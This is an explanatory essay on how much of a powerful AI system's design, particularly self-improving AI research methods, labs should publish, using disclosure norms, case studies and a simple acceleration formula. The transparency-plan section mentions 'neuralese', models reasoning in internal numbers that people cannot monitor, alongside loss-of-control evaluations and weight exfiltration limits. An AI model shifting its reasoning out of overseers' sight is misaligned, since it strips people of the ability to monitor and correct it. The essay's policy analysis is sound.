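# Publishing partial designs of powerful AI systems: what to withhold and what readers are owed

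## What partial publication is and how it reached AI research

Partial publication means describing a system or a research result while deliberately leaving out details that others would need to reproduce it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is usually a paper or company post that explains what a system does and roughly how it works but omits the code, data or settings behind it. Some authors do this to keep a tool from people who would do harm with it, some to keep a lead over competitors, and some for both reasons. Biologists and computer security researchers faced this choice before AI researchers, who took much of their early thinking about it from computer security.

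### Basic terms

The *architecture* of an AI system is its design, including its components, how they connect and how the system learns. Today's leading language models use the Transformer, an architecture in which each word of a text draws information from the other words through weightings that the network learns.

*Implementation details* are what a builder needs beyond the idea, such as code, training settings, data and trained weights (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A bad learning rate can ruin a model whose architecture is sound.

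A *self-modifying system* is an AI system that changes its own code, weights or training process, or designs its successor. An example would be an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) that rewrote the program that trains its next version.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A method for imitating a particular person's voice can give speech back to a patient and can also help a fraudster pose as someone's daughter. Biology regulators have used a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern." The 2024 US policy, as reproduced in the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, limited that category to life-science work whose products "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat." The White House science office approved a replacement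 in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. If the old test were applied to AI, the word "directly" would exclude most papers on architectures, because someone has to build the system before anyone can misapply it.

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The standard example is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), by the philosopher who coined the term, distinguishes data hazards, where specifics such as that sequence or a bomb blueprint are dangerous, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough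 to prompt others to pursue it successfully. Bostrom also notes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. Partial publication that withholds code and data therefore addresses the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard in place.

### Between full release and silence

Partial publication is anything between releasing a paper with its code, data and weights and releasing nothing, not even the news that a team has a result. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out a range from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (a program's steps in outline), to source code with trained models and tutorials. They reasoned that the less a team shares, the more skill and computing another team needs to recreate the capability. Sharing less therefore lowers the risk of misuse,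 but it also slows research and hinders legitimate applications.

| What the team releases | What a reader can do | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, code, data and weights | Run, study and alter the system | Hardware to run it |
| Paper and code | Train a new version | Data and computing |
| Paper with the method in outline | Assess the idea and try to rebuild it | Code, settings, data and computing |
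| Announcement of the result | Learn that it is possible | The method and everything else |
| Use through an online interface | Use the system on the owner's terms | The whole design |
| Nothing | Nothing | Everything, including the idea |

Many groups already occupied the middle of this table in 2018. Brundage and colleagues mention teams that published an algorithm's source code without the settings that made it work, or that described a project and kept back one component of the pipeline that prepared its data. (An author who simply forgets to list the settings leaves the same gap, but has not decided anything.)

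Authors can also decide separately how much of each part of a project to release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, lists these parts as insights, data, model, code and interface. A team might share a dataset large enough for others to check its results but too small to train a strong model. Or it might release training code that runs on a single graphics processor and withhold the version that runs on hundreds. Authors can also choose when to release material and to whom.

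The interface row differs from the others because a company that offers a model only through an online service gives the public the capability but none of the design, except what a determined user can infer by querying the model. An architecture paper gives readers the design but no working system. Openness therefore has at least two dimensions, access to the capability and access to the design, and each is associated with a different harm.

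### Coordinated disclosure and the 2018 report

Security researchers have settled on a process for handling the flaws they find in other people's software, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps manage such cases, describes the steps. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the organization that makes or maintains the product. The vendor confirms the report, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix, usually a software patch. The parties then publish the flaw and the fix together, and users install the fix. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors share the flaw, a third party can step in as coordinator. The parties wait for a fix before publishing because announcing the flaw earlier would give attackers an advantage until the fix arrived.

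A vendor has little reason to hurry if the person who found a flaw will wait forever, so finders set deadlines. From 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and allowed up to 30 more for users to install it. In a later trial, the team also began to publish a notice within about a week of each report, giving the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). This was partial publication on a small scale, because outsiders learned that a product had a flaw but nothing about how to exploit it.

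The deadlines are now shrinking. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that Project Zero had dropped the 30 extra days and would, with few exceptions, publish 90 days after reporting a flaw. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both teams say they made the change mainly because AI models have made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for worse flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity affects the damage a flaw can do but not the chance of its discovery. The teams' shared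 reason also matters for AI designs, because withholding a design delays others only by roughly the time they would need to find it themselves, and that time can shrink sharply.

The proposal to bring such habits into AI research came in February 2018, when Brundage and colleagues published the results of a workshop held in Oxford the year before. The 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. They recommended that AI researchers identify best practices in fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use work, such as computer security, and adopt those that fit. They suggested a confidential channel for reporting flaws in AI systems, such as vulnerability to doctored inputs that make a model misclassify an image. They went further by asking whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings about AI itself, as security researchers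 hold back an exploit until the developer has had a chance to fix the software.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that a team could assess the risks of a result before deciding how much of it to publish. It could also offer a capability through a central service without sharing the code, or share sensitive work only with organizations that met agreed standards of security and ethics. The nearest precedent was in computer security, where researchers often publish a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible, instead of a fully working exploit. Brundage and colleagues also imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until safeguards were ready, while still giving the researchers credit for being first.

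The authors made these proposals tentatively, framing most as questions for research, and stressed the benefits of openness. They also observed that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. They asked anyone who adopted the new practices to state their reasons publicly, so that concern about misuse would not become an excuse for commercial secrecy.

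By that August the idea had reached the press. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* described a middle course in which researchers publish their results but withhold code or training data that others could easily repurpose for harm. The next year OpenAI followed a version of this approach when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The comparison with security gave AI researchers a vocabulary and a respectable precedent, but it has limits, since a published AI design usually has no vendor who could issue a patch.

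### Misuse and acceleration

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine the security of others. It excludes competition between developers who cut corners on safety, though it describes this as a real and urgent threat. The harm that a paper on an architecture could cause is mostly of the kind the report excludes.

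Here, misuse means doing damage with a system that its makers have released. Acceleration is how much sooner other developers can build something because of a publication. Measuring either requires looking at the publication's *marginal effect*, the difference it makes compared with what would have become known anyway.

A criminal who wants to send thousands of personally tailored scam messages can start this afternoon with a capable model whose weights are downloadable, or through a poorly guarded interface. A paper on a better architecture is less useful to him than an existing model, because he has neither the hardware nor the staff to build what it describes. The people who can act on the paper are the "suitably prepared" developers of Bostrom's idea hazard, who already have the computing power, data and engineers. Nearly all of them will be competitors with lawful aims. The paper therefore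 chiefly changes when they can build a stronger system.

Bostrom's discussion of military research gives one reason to call that a harm. A country far ahead of its rivals may lose by inventing the next generation of weapons early, because the knowledge leaks and both sides move faster toward weapons that make war more destructive. With AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control, the worry is that everyone builds them sooner, with less time to test them and make laws. The publishing company also loses its lead through the same leak, which Bostrom classifies separately as an intellectual property hazard. That loss falls on the company, and the public has no particular reason to mind it. But withholding the same few pages prevents both losses, so an outsider cannot tell from the omission alone which one the company cared about. One of Partnership on AI's cautionary scenarios describes a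 firm that presents the protection of its intellectual property as social responsibility.

The two harms can overlap. If a method can run on ordinary hardware, its description may be nearly as useful to a criminal as the finished system. Paul Scharre, a security analyst, told Axios he would suppress a harmful finding that was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. AI is making reproduction easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must replicate the results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The test does not measure whether a model can rebuild a system from a description alone, which is harder.

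Acceleration is a greater concern when the design is for AI research itself, because a rival who adopts a faster way of building models can use it to build the next one too. Such methods are already in daily use. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. By September, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the model was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. ABC News notes that some companies apply the term "self-improvement" to any contribution by AI to a better model, while others apply it only to fully autonomous work.

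The leading laboratories publish figures like these but little about the methods behind them. In one of its standard tests, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic published the speedups but not the code changes that produced them, so this example belongs in the announcements row of the table above.

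### An invented lab

An invented example, with made-up numbers, illustrates the choice. A small lab has an agent that rewrites its own training code, and the rewrites have cut the computing needed to train a model to a given test score to a third of what it was. A larger rival is working on the same problem and would find the method on its own in 12 months. If the lab publishes a partial description that reports the reduction and outlines the method but omits the code, the rival needs 5 months, compared with 1 month if the lab publishes the full paper and code.

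The partial description thus speeds the rival up by 7 months, and full publication by 11. Leaving out the code delays the rival by only the 4-month difference, so most of the acceleration comes from the outline and the news that the method works. The rival can then train three models for the price of one, or spend the same budget on a stronger one. A criminal with a laptop gains almost nothing from the description. A real lab would know only its own saving for certain and would have to estimate the other figures. The 12 months would be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on work that the rival keeps secret.

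## The case for publishing everything, part or nothing

In the invented example, publishing an outline of the method shortens the lab's lead by seven months, and publishing the full paper with code shortens it by eleven. Those figures don't include what everyone else gains from reading the paper. People who favor openness think outside scrutiny is worth the lost months, but those who favor silence think even the outline gives away too much. An author who publishes in part hopes to get most of the scrutiny and keep most of the lead, but may not manage either.

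### Publishing everything

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), published six years after his paper on information hazards, was one of the first academic analyses of openness in AI. It defines openness as promptly releasing all relevant source code and freely publishing algorithms and ideas. Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to build a system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such a system to use it for the common good.

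His most interesting argument for openness is about self-deception. A developer who overrates a model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails at its tasks, but one who overrates its safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Outside critics should therefore help safety work more than performance. Outsiders may also choose to work on safety more often than insiders, since they would share in the benefits of a safe system but not in the profits of a fast one.

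Openness also makes it harder for one small group to monopolize AI, though it does not spread power evenly. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and computing power goes largely to those who are already rich. A university group that reads the complete design of a leading model still cannot afford to train it.

Bostrom worried mainly that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. Suppose a safety mechanism needs six months of extra work after the rest of a system is running. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one whose rivals have the same code cannot. If there are many rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if the mechanism makes the system slower.

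Bostrom thought that a lab that publishes long before the critical stage gives away little, because the information would have spread by then anyway. But if the lab reserves the right to stop publishing later, nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. The argument for early openness is also weaker now than in 2017, because a developer whose model already leads a quarter of its research, as Anthropic's does, can hardly assume that the critical stage is far off.

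In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a form of openness that would avoid the race. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would jointly limit the pace of development, and developers would see nearly all of one another's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, listed its principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, with buying time first and research transparency second.

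A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), explains how this would work. Companies would train models in special data centers and log their code, prompts and the models' written reasoning in a database that anyone could query. The weights would be stored in a separate database that no person could read. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would let code and descriptions of algorithms through easily, but the weights are so large that smuggling them out would be very slow.

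The project expects this to weaken the race, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors receive the same day. Its example is "neuralese," a way for models to reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, which helps people monitor models, but each company has a motive to study neuralese in case a rival adopts it first. If all companies could see each other's research, none could keep the advantage, and the others would notice if one tried.

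This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expected openness to make the race tighter, but Plan A binds every developer. A general rule of that kind reduces the reward for inventing algorithms, and Bostrom allowed that it might slow progress. He thought a single lab publishing by choice would probably speed progress up, because its rivals keep their incentives and get the result without doing the work. An author deciding what to put in one paper has no treaty to hold competitors back, so Plan A offers that author little support for full publication.

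The project also acknowledges that published algorithms would help any secret effort that ignored the treaty, though it considers this danger less serious than bad regulation. It adds that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as testing their own models for misbehavior, if they could not keep the results private.

Ajeya Cotra supports the idea based on her experience at METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems. She helped produce its 2026 report on loss-of-control risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that METR had to make each question's connection to the risk immediately obvious. It could ask whether the companies' models used neuralese, and all four answered that they did not, but it could not ask for a detailed description of their training to look for anything relevant.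 For months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers, and when other people joined in, they raised considerations that the group had not thought of.

Cotra does not expect total transparency, because it would destroy very valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) makes a narrower proposal, asking outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Competitors rarely share details privately, so they learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents. Publishing the evidence also lets independent scientists join the argument and lets readers judge how well an evaluator did. Cotra accepts that some redaction will remain. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,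 described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion nine years earlier. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. Neither his argument nor Cotra's requires a lab to publish its training code. The case for publishing evidence about risk is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing instructions on how to build the system.

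### Publishing nothing

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*). MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

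MIRI's staff worried that learning how to control AI might also teach people how to build it. Soares illustrated this with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes errors visible but speeds nothing up. MIRI would gladly publish a discovery like that. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to finding the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own discoveries would resemble, and finding out might take a long time.

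Soares also argued that secrecy helped the researchers think. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined, and people reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing. This is plausible, but the evidence was the impressions of people who already favored the policy.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to find recruits, get useful criticism from outsiders and convince donors that its work deserved support. Soares added that the longer MIRI waited to release something, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort discovering it themselves. Even so, he thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

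The policy also rested on the belief that MIRI's early results were of little use to anyone else, which may not hold elsewhere. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations. If a lab had a working self-modifying agent, rivals could use its result immediately, which would make secrecy more attractive but also make an outside check more urgent.

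Even MIRI told readers something about its research, as an organization that needs staff and money must. It said that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, and that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell.

A stricter argument for silence is that any announcement of success shows rivals where to look. This is Bostrom's idea hazard again, and it has prompted weapons programs even when nobody had shared instructions. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began its bioweapons program after hearing how much American officials feared one.

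The more specific an AI announcement is, the more it gives away. The leading developers already know that AI can help with AI research. Learning that one particular kind of rewrite cut training costs to a third would narrow a rival's search far more than hearing that general fact again. Lewis and colleagues also distinguish between possible recipients of dangerous information. Publishing an easy idea changes little for sophisticated groups, which will probably rediscover it anyway, but it could give a less capable group an idea it might never have found.

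Algorithms are also hard to keep secret, because researchers can remember them and change jobs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, and 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could leave it. If they could neither leave nor send anything out, the estimate is still 14%. The project calls these numbers very rough and says its staff are not security experts. If the estimates are anywhere near right, an ordinary company that publishes nothing will slow the spread of its algorithms but not stop it.

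For some people that is enough. One commenter in a forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* argued that it would be an improvement if no insight discovered inside OpenAI ever got out, because the exchange of ideas between labs makes the field move quickly. But the lab's own staff can keep developing the method with nobody outside to question their judgment of its safety, and the public and its representatives have no reason to prepare for something they have not heard of. Bostrom pointed out that society can prepare if it knows a project's capabilities and plans, without seeing the technical details.

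### Publishing part

An author who publishes part of a design tries to warn governments and other researchers that something is possible without explaining how to build it. The author still gets credit for finding it first, and anyone who wants to copy it still has work to do.

During the dispute over GPT-2, law professor Rebecca Crootof set out the main argument for caution in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Crootof observed that a team can always release research later but nobody can contain it once it is out, which is a reason to hold back if the harms are hard to foresee. Crootof also warned against taking this argument too far, because some harm is always unforeseeable and an author who waits for certainty will never publish anything useful.

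The argument that one can always publish later depends on learning something in the meantime. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that releasing the details now would bring other researchers a benefit worth 4 over the next year, with a one in ten chance of causing harm worth 100. The expected harm is 10, so it is better to wait a year if tests during that time will reveal whether the danger is real. But if nobody outside the team is allowed to examine the details, the author may learn nothing. The risk would then still be one in ten, and the other researchers would have lost a benefit worth 4.

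It also applies only to the part that the author holds back. The announcement is as irreversible as any other publication. Critics can therefore argue that partial publication has the drawbacks of both openness and silence, because it alerts rivals and attackers while preventing readers from checking the work. Whether they are right depends on how much the announcement helps the wrong people and whether the right people can get the missing part some other way. In one case from biology, getting the missing part to the right people went badly.

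### Botulinum toxin type H

Redacted papers have been rare in American biology. A 1985 presidential directive left fundamental research either classified or free to publish, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). Journals that received worrying papers almost always printed them in full.

In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* made an exception and let a team leave out the genetic sequence of what looked like a new botulinum toxin. The team, led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health, had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby and named it type H. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the antitoxins the team tried did not stop this one. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* (2013) reported that the team withheld the sequence so that nobody could make the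 toxin before an antitoxin existed.

Some people who shared the concern disagreed with publishing the paper without the sequence. One of the journal's reviewers thought the sequence too risky to print for now but saw little value in the paper without it, and suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own bird flu research had caused an earlier dispute, also asked why publication could not wait for an antitoxin. David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, told the health reporter Helen Branswell that the finding was important enough for scientists to hear about promptly.

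But scientists could do little with the news. In NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014), the German researcher Andreas Rummel complained that laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the toxin without at least part of the sequence. Arnon had refused requests for material from both Rummel and Eric Johnson, a botulinum specialist in Wisconsin, so neither could tell whether the toxin was new. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 to find out whether existing treatments worked against it, but did not receive the strain until January 2014.

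Arnon's department had told the press that federal agencies wanted the sequence kept secret. It later withdrew that claim, and George Korch, a federal health official, confirmed in a letter to the journal that the government had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor attached conditions to publication (*Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, 2014).

The alarm faded once other laboratories had the strain. Food and Drug Administration scientists published the sequence in December 2014, knowing that the CDC's early tests looked reassuring. In June 2015, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Novel botulinum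 toxin less dangerous than thought* (2015).

Later work mostly supported this result. In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016), Pellett, Tepp and colleagues purified the toxin and found that available antitoxins neutralized it. It was also less potent in mice than the familiar type A1. But in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, pointed out that neutralizing it took about 500 times as much antitoxin as type A1 required, so a single vial might not be enough for some patients. The toxin was treatable, but Arnon had reason to find it unusual.

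In this case, partial publication had the disadvantages of both publishing everything and publishing nothing. Anyone looking for a weapon could learn of a supposedly untreatable toxin, while most of the people who could have tested whether it was untreatable had no access to it. Lewis and colleagues add that the secrecy meant fewer groups could work on a treatment.

But most of the damage came from the refusal to share the strain, and that refusal began two years before the papers appeared. If the CDC had received the strain in 2011, it might have shown that the antitoxin worked before there was anything to redact. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share the material with reputable scientists. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the decision to redact the papers but argued that other laboratories should have received the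 sequence in confidence. A more recent proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026), also combines criteria for redacting methods with secure access for legitimate researchers.

### AlphaFold 3

The dispute over AlphaFold 3 was less about danger. Google DeepMind's model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the trained weights. Biologists could use the model only through a web server, which limited them to ten predictions a day.

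Within days a group of scientists wrote to the journal to object, as Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, an article in a biotechnology magazine, says more than 1,000 people eventually signed the letter. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write it, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The journal had accepted pseudocode instead, which the letter writers expected would take months to turn into a working program. The server would not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims.

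Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when it decides whether authors may withhold code. DeepMind gave a commercial reason. According to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company thought the server balanced researchers' access with its own business interests, since its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the biochemistry society ASBMB, pointed out that the journal, not the company, had given the biosecurity explanation.

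DeepMind soon promised to open the model within six months. On November 11, 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that the code and weights were available for academic use. Anyone could download the code for noncommercial purposes, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. The change appears to have resulted from the scientists' criticism rather than any new finding about risk.

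Whether this was a bad outcome depends on the alternative. Other scientists would have had six more months to test the model properly if DeepMind had released everything in May, but they would have had neither the server nor the pseudocode if it had published nothing. One Retraction Watch reader preferred restricted publication because the company could easily have kept its advance to itself.

The ASBMB article suggested that DeepMind could instead have described AlphaFold 3 in a preprint or a blog post and gone to a journal once the code was ready. Biologists would still have had the server, and nobody would have assumed that reviewers had checked the code. Much of the anger was about a leading journal approving claims that its own reviewer could not test. An AI lab that withholds part of a design can avoid this complaint by publishing the rest outside a journal.

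### Disagreements about facts and about values

These disputes mix several questions that are easier to handle separately. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, accepted that some researchers value openness for its own sake and will oppose any restriction on principle. But they suspected that most disagreements come from different factual beliefs about how large the risks are, whether withholding prevents misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon.

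The argument over type H was largely about how great the risk was, and experiments on mice and cultured nerve cells settled most of it. AI has no equally convenient test, because someone may have to run a method of self-improvement at full scale to find out whether it is dangerous there.

Whether withholding an AI design works depends partly on how quickly others would find the same design, and partly on what people do with the delay. A three-month delay does little good if nobody outside the lab can test the method during that time and the lab uses the time to build its next model.

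Soares thought that MIRI would have less reason for secrecy if very advanced AI was close, because its theories would not have time to influence how other people built it. But a lab with a method that already works has more reason for secrecy in that case, because rivals could apply the method to the systems that people worry about.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also distinguish between what an author releases, when, and to whom. The complaints in the two cases differed over who should have access. Keim did not object to keeping the type H sequence out of the journal, but he wanted qualified laboratories to have it. The scientists who wrote to *Nature* wanted their whole field, not just a few laboratories, to have the AlphaFold 3 code at the time of publication.

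Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and thought that superintelligence might greatly lengthen the lives of people who survive to see it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would see little harm in waiting a few years, and has far more reason to fear a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing. The two could agree that a paper would bring superintelligence forward by six months and slightly raise the chance of disaster, and still disagree about whether to publish it.

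## Estimating what a published design would change

Someone has to estimate how much sooner publishing a design would bring superintelligence, say six months, before people can argue about whether that is acceptable. A good starting point is the framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which addresses the slightly different question of whether publishing AI research makes deliberate misuse of it more or less likely. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security, and they doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

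### Who gains from a publication

A paper about a dangerous capability can help people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two effects. An author first considers whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or getting it from one another. If so, the paper changes little. The author then considers whether attackers could find the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which might take an afternoon or require a large laboratory.

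A publication most helps people skilled enough to apply its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and who falls in it depends on what the author releases. An original idea helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Trained weights matter most to people who cannot pay for the training.

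Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. They also need a defense that works, so the author has to estimate how many more people would look for one after publication, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Suppose a lab has found a better way to clone voices. Most fraudsters could not invent the method but could run the code, so releasing the code would help them a lot. Banks already know about fake voices (by 2019 criminals had used one to impersonate a chief executive over the phone), so publishing the paper would do little to alert them. Software might detect the fakes, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Without it, people would have to give up the useful habit of trusting familiar voices. On security grounds, the lab should probably withhold the code.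 Shevlane and Dafoe stress that security is only one consideration. The benefit to patients who have lost their voices could still outweigh the harm.

### Why software flaws are different

Publishing a software flaw, by contrast, usually helps defenders more than attackers, provided the vendor has had time to prepare a patch that defenders can use immediately. The vendor can often write one within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so publication may tell them nothing new.

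Other fields have no equivalent of the patch. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one.

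Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these cases than to software. AI imitates what people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Automatic detection is a limited defense. When the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output with a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

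Even software patches are less dependable than the comparison assumes. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to exploit at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully patched only 26% of flaws.

But AI bug-hunting has not brought the wave of attacks that some people expected. According to an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by The Next Web, attackers exploit 1.4% of published flaws, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. However, attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

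So disclosure still seems to favor defenders of software, even when patching is slow. This gives little reassurance to someone publishing a way to build stronger AI, because they can describe a safety measure in the same paper but cannot install it in other people's systems, and rivals may leave it out if it slows them down.

### Calculating acceleration

For a new architecture, the main worry is a rival developer who gets it early and hurries. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers only deliberate misuse, but in an appendix they suggest extending it to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. The questions about attackers then become questions about time. How long would the rival need to discover the method alone, and how long would it need to rebuild the method from what the author published? Acceleration is the difference:

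*acceleration = time to independent discovery − time to rebuild after publication*

If rebuilding would take longer than discovery, the paper does not help the rival and the acceleration is zero.

According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly treated a discovery as making information arrive earlier. The summary adds that solving a problem also frees whoever would have solved it later to work on something else. The formula leaves this out, so it may understate what the rival gains.

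Full release would speed up the invented lab's rival by 12 − 1 = 11 months, and the outline by 12 − 5 = 7 months, so withholding the code would delay the rival by 4 months.

Now suppose coding agents improve until the rival can rebuild the method from the outline in 2 months. The outline then saves the rival 10 months, and withholding the code delays the rival by only 1 month. That is a quarter of the earlier delay, although the lab has withheld the same material.

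Better agents would probably also help the rival find the method on its own. The last row of the table shows the result if they halve the time that takes. All figures are in months.

| Case | Discover alone | Rebuild from outline | Rebuild from code | Acceleration from outline | Acceleration from full release | Delay from withholding code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
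| Faster rebuilding | 12 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Faster rebuilding and discovery | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Halving the discovery time makes the outline much less harmful, but withholding the code still delays the rival by one month. Both accelerations include the discovery time, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the gap between the two rebuilding times. An author who has already decided to publish an outline can therefore decide about the code without knowing when the rival would have found the method. This doesn't hold if the rival would find the method on its own before it could rebuild it from the outline.

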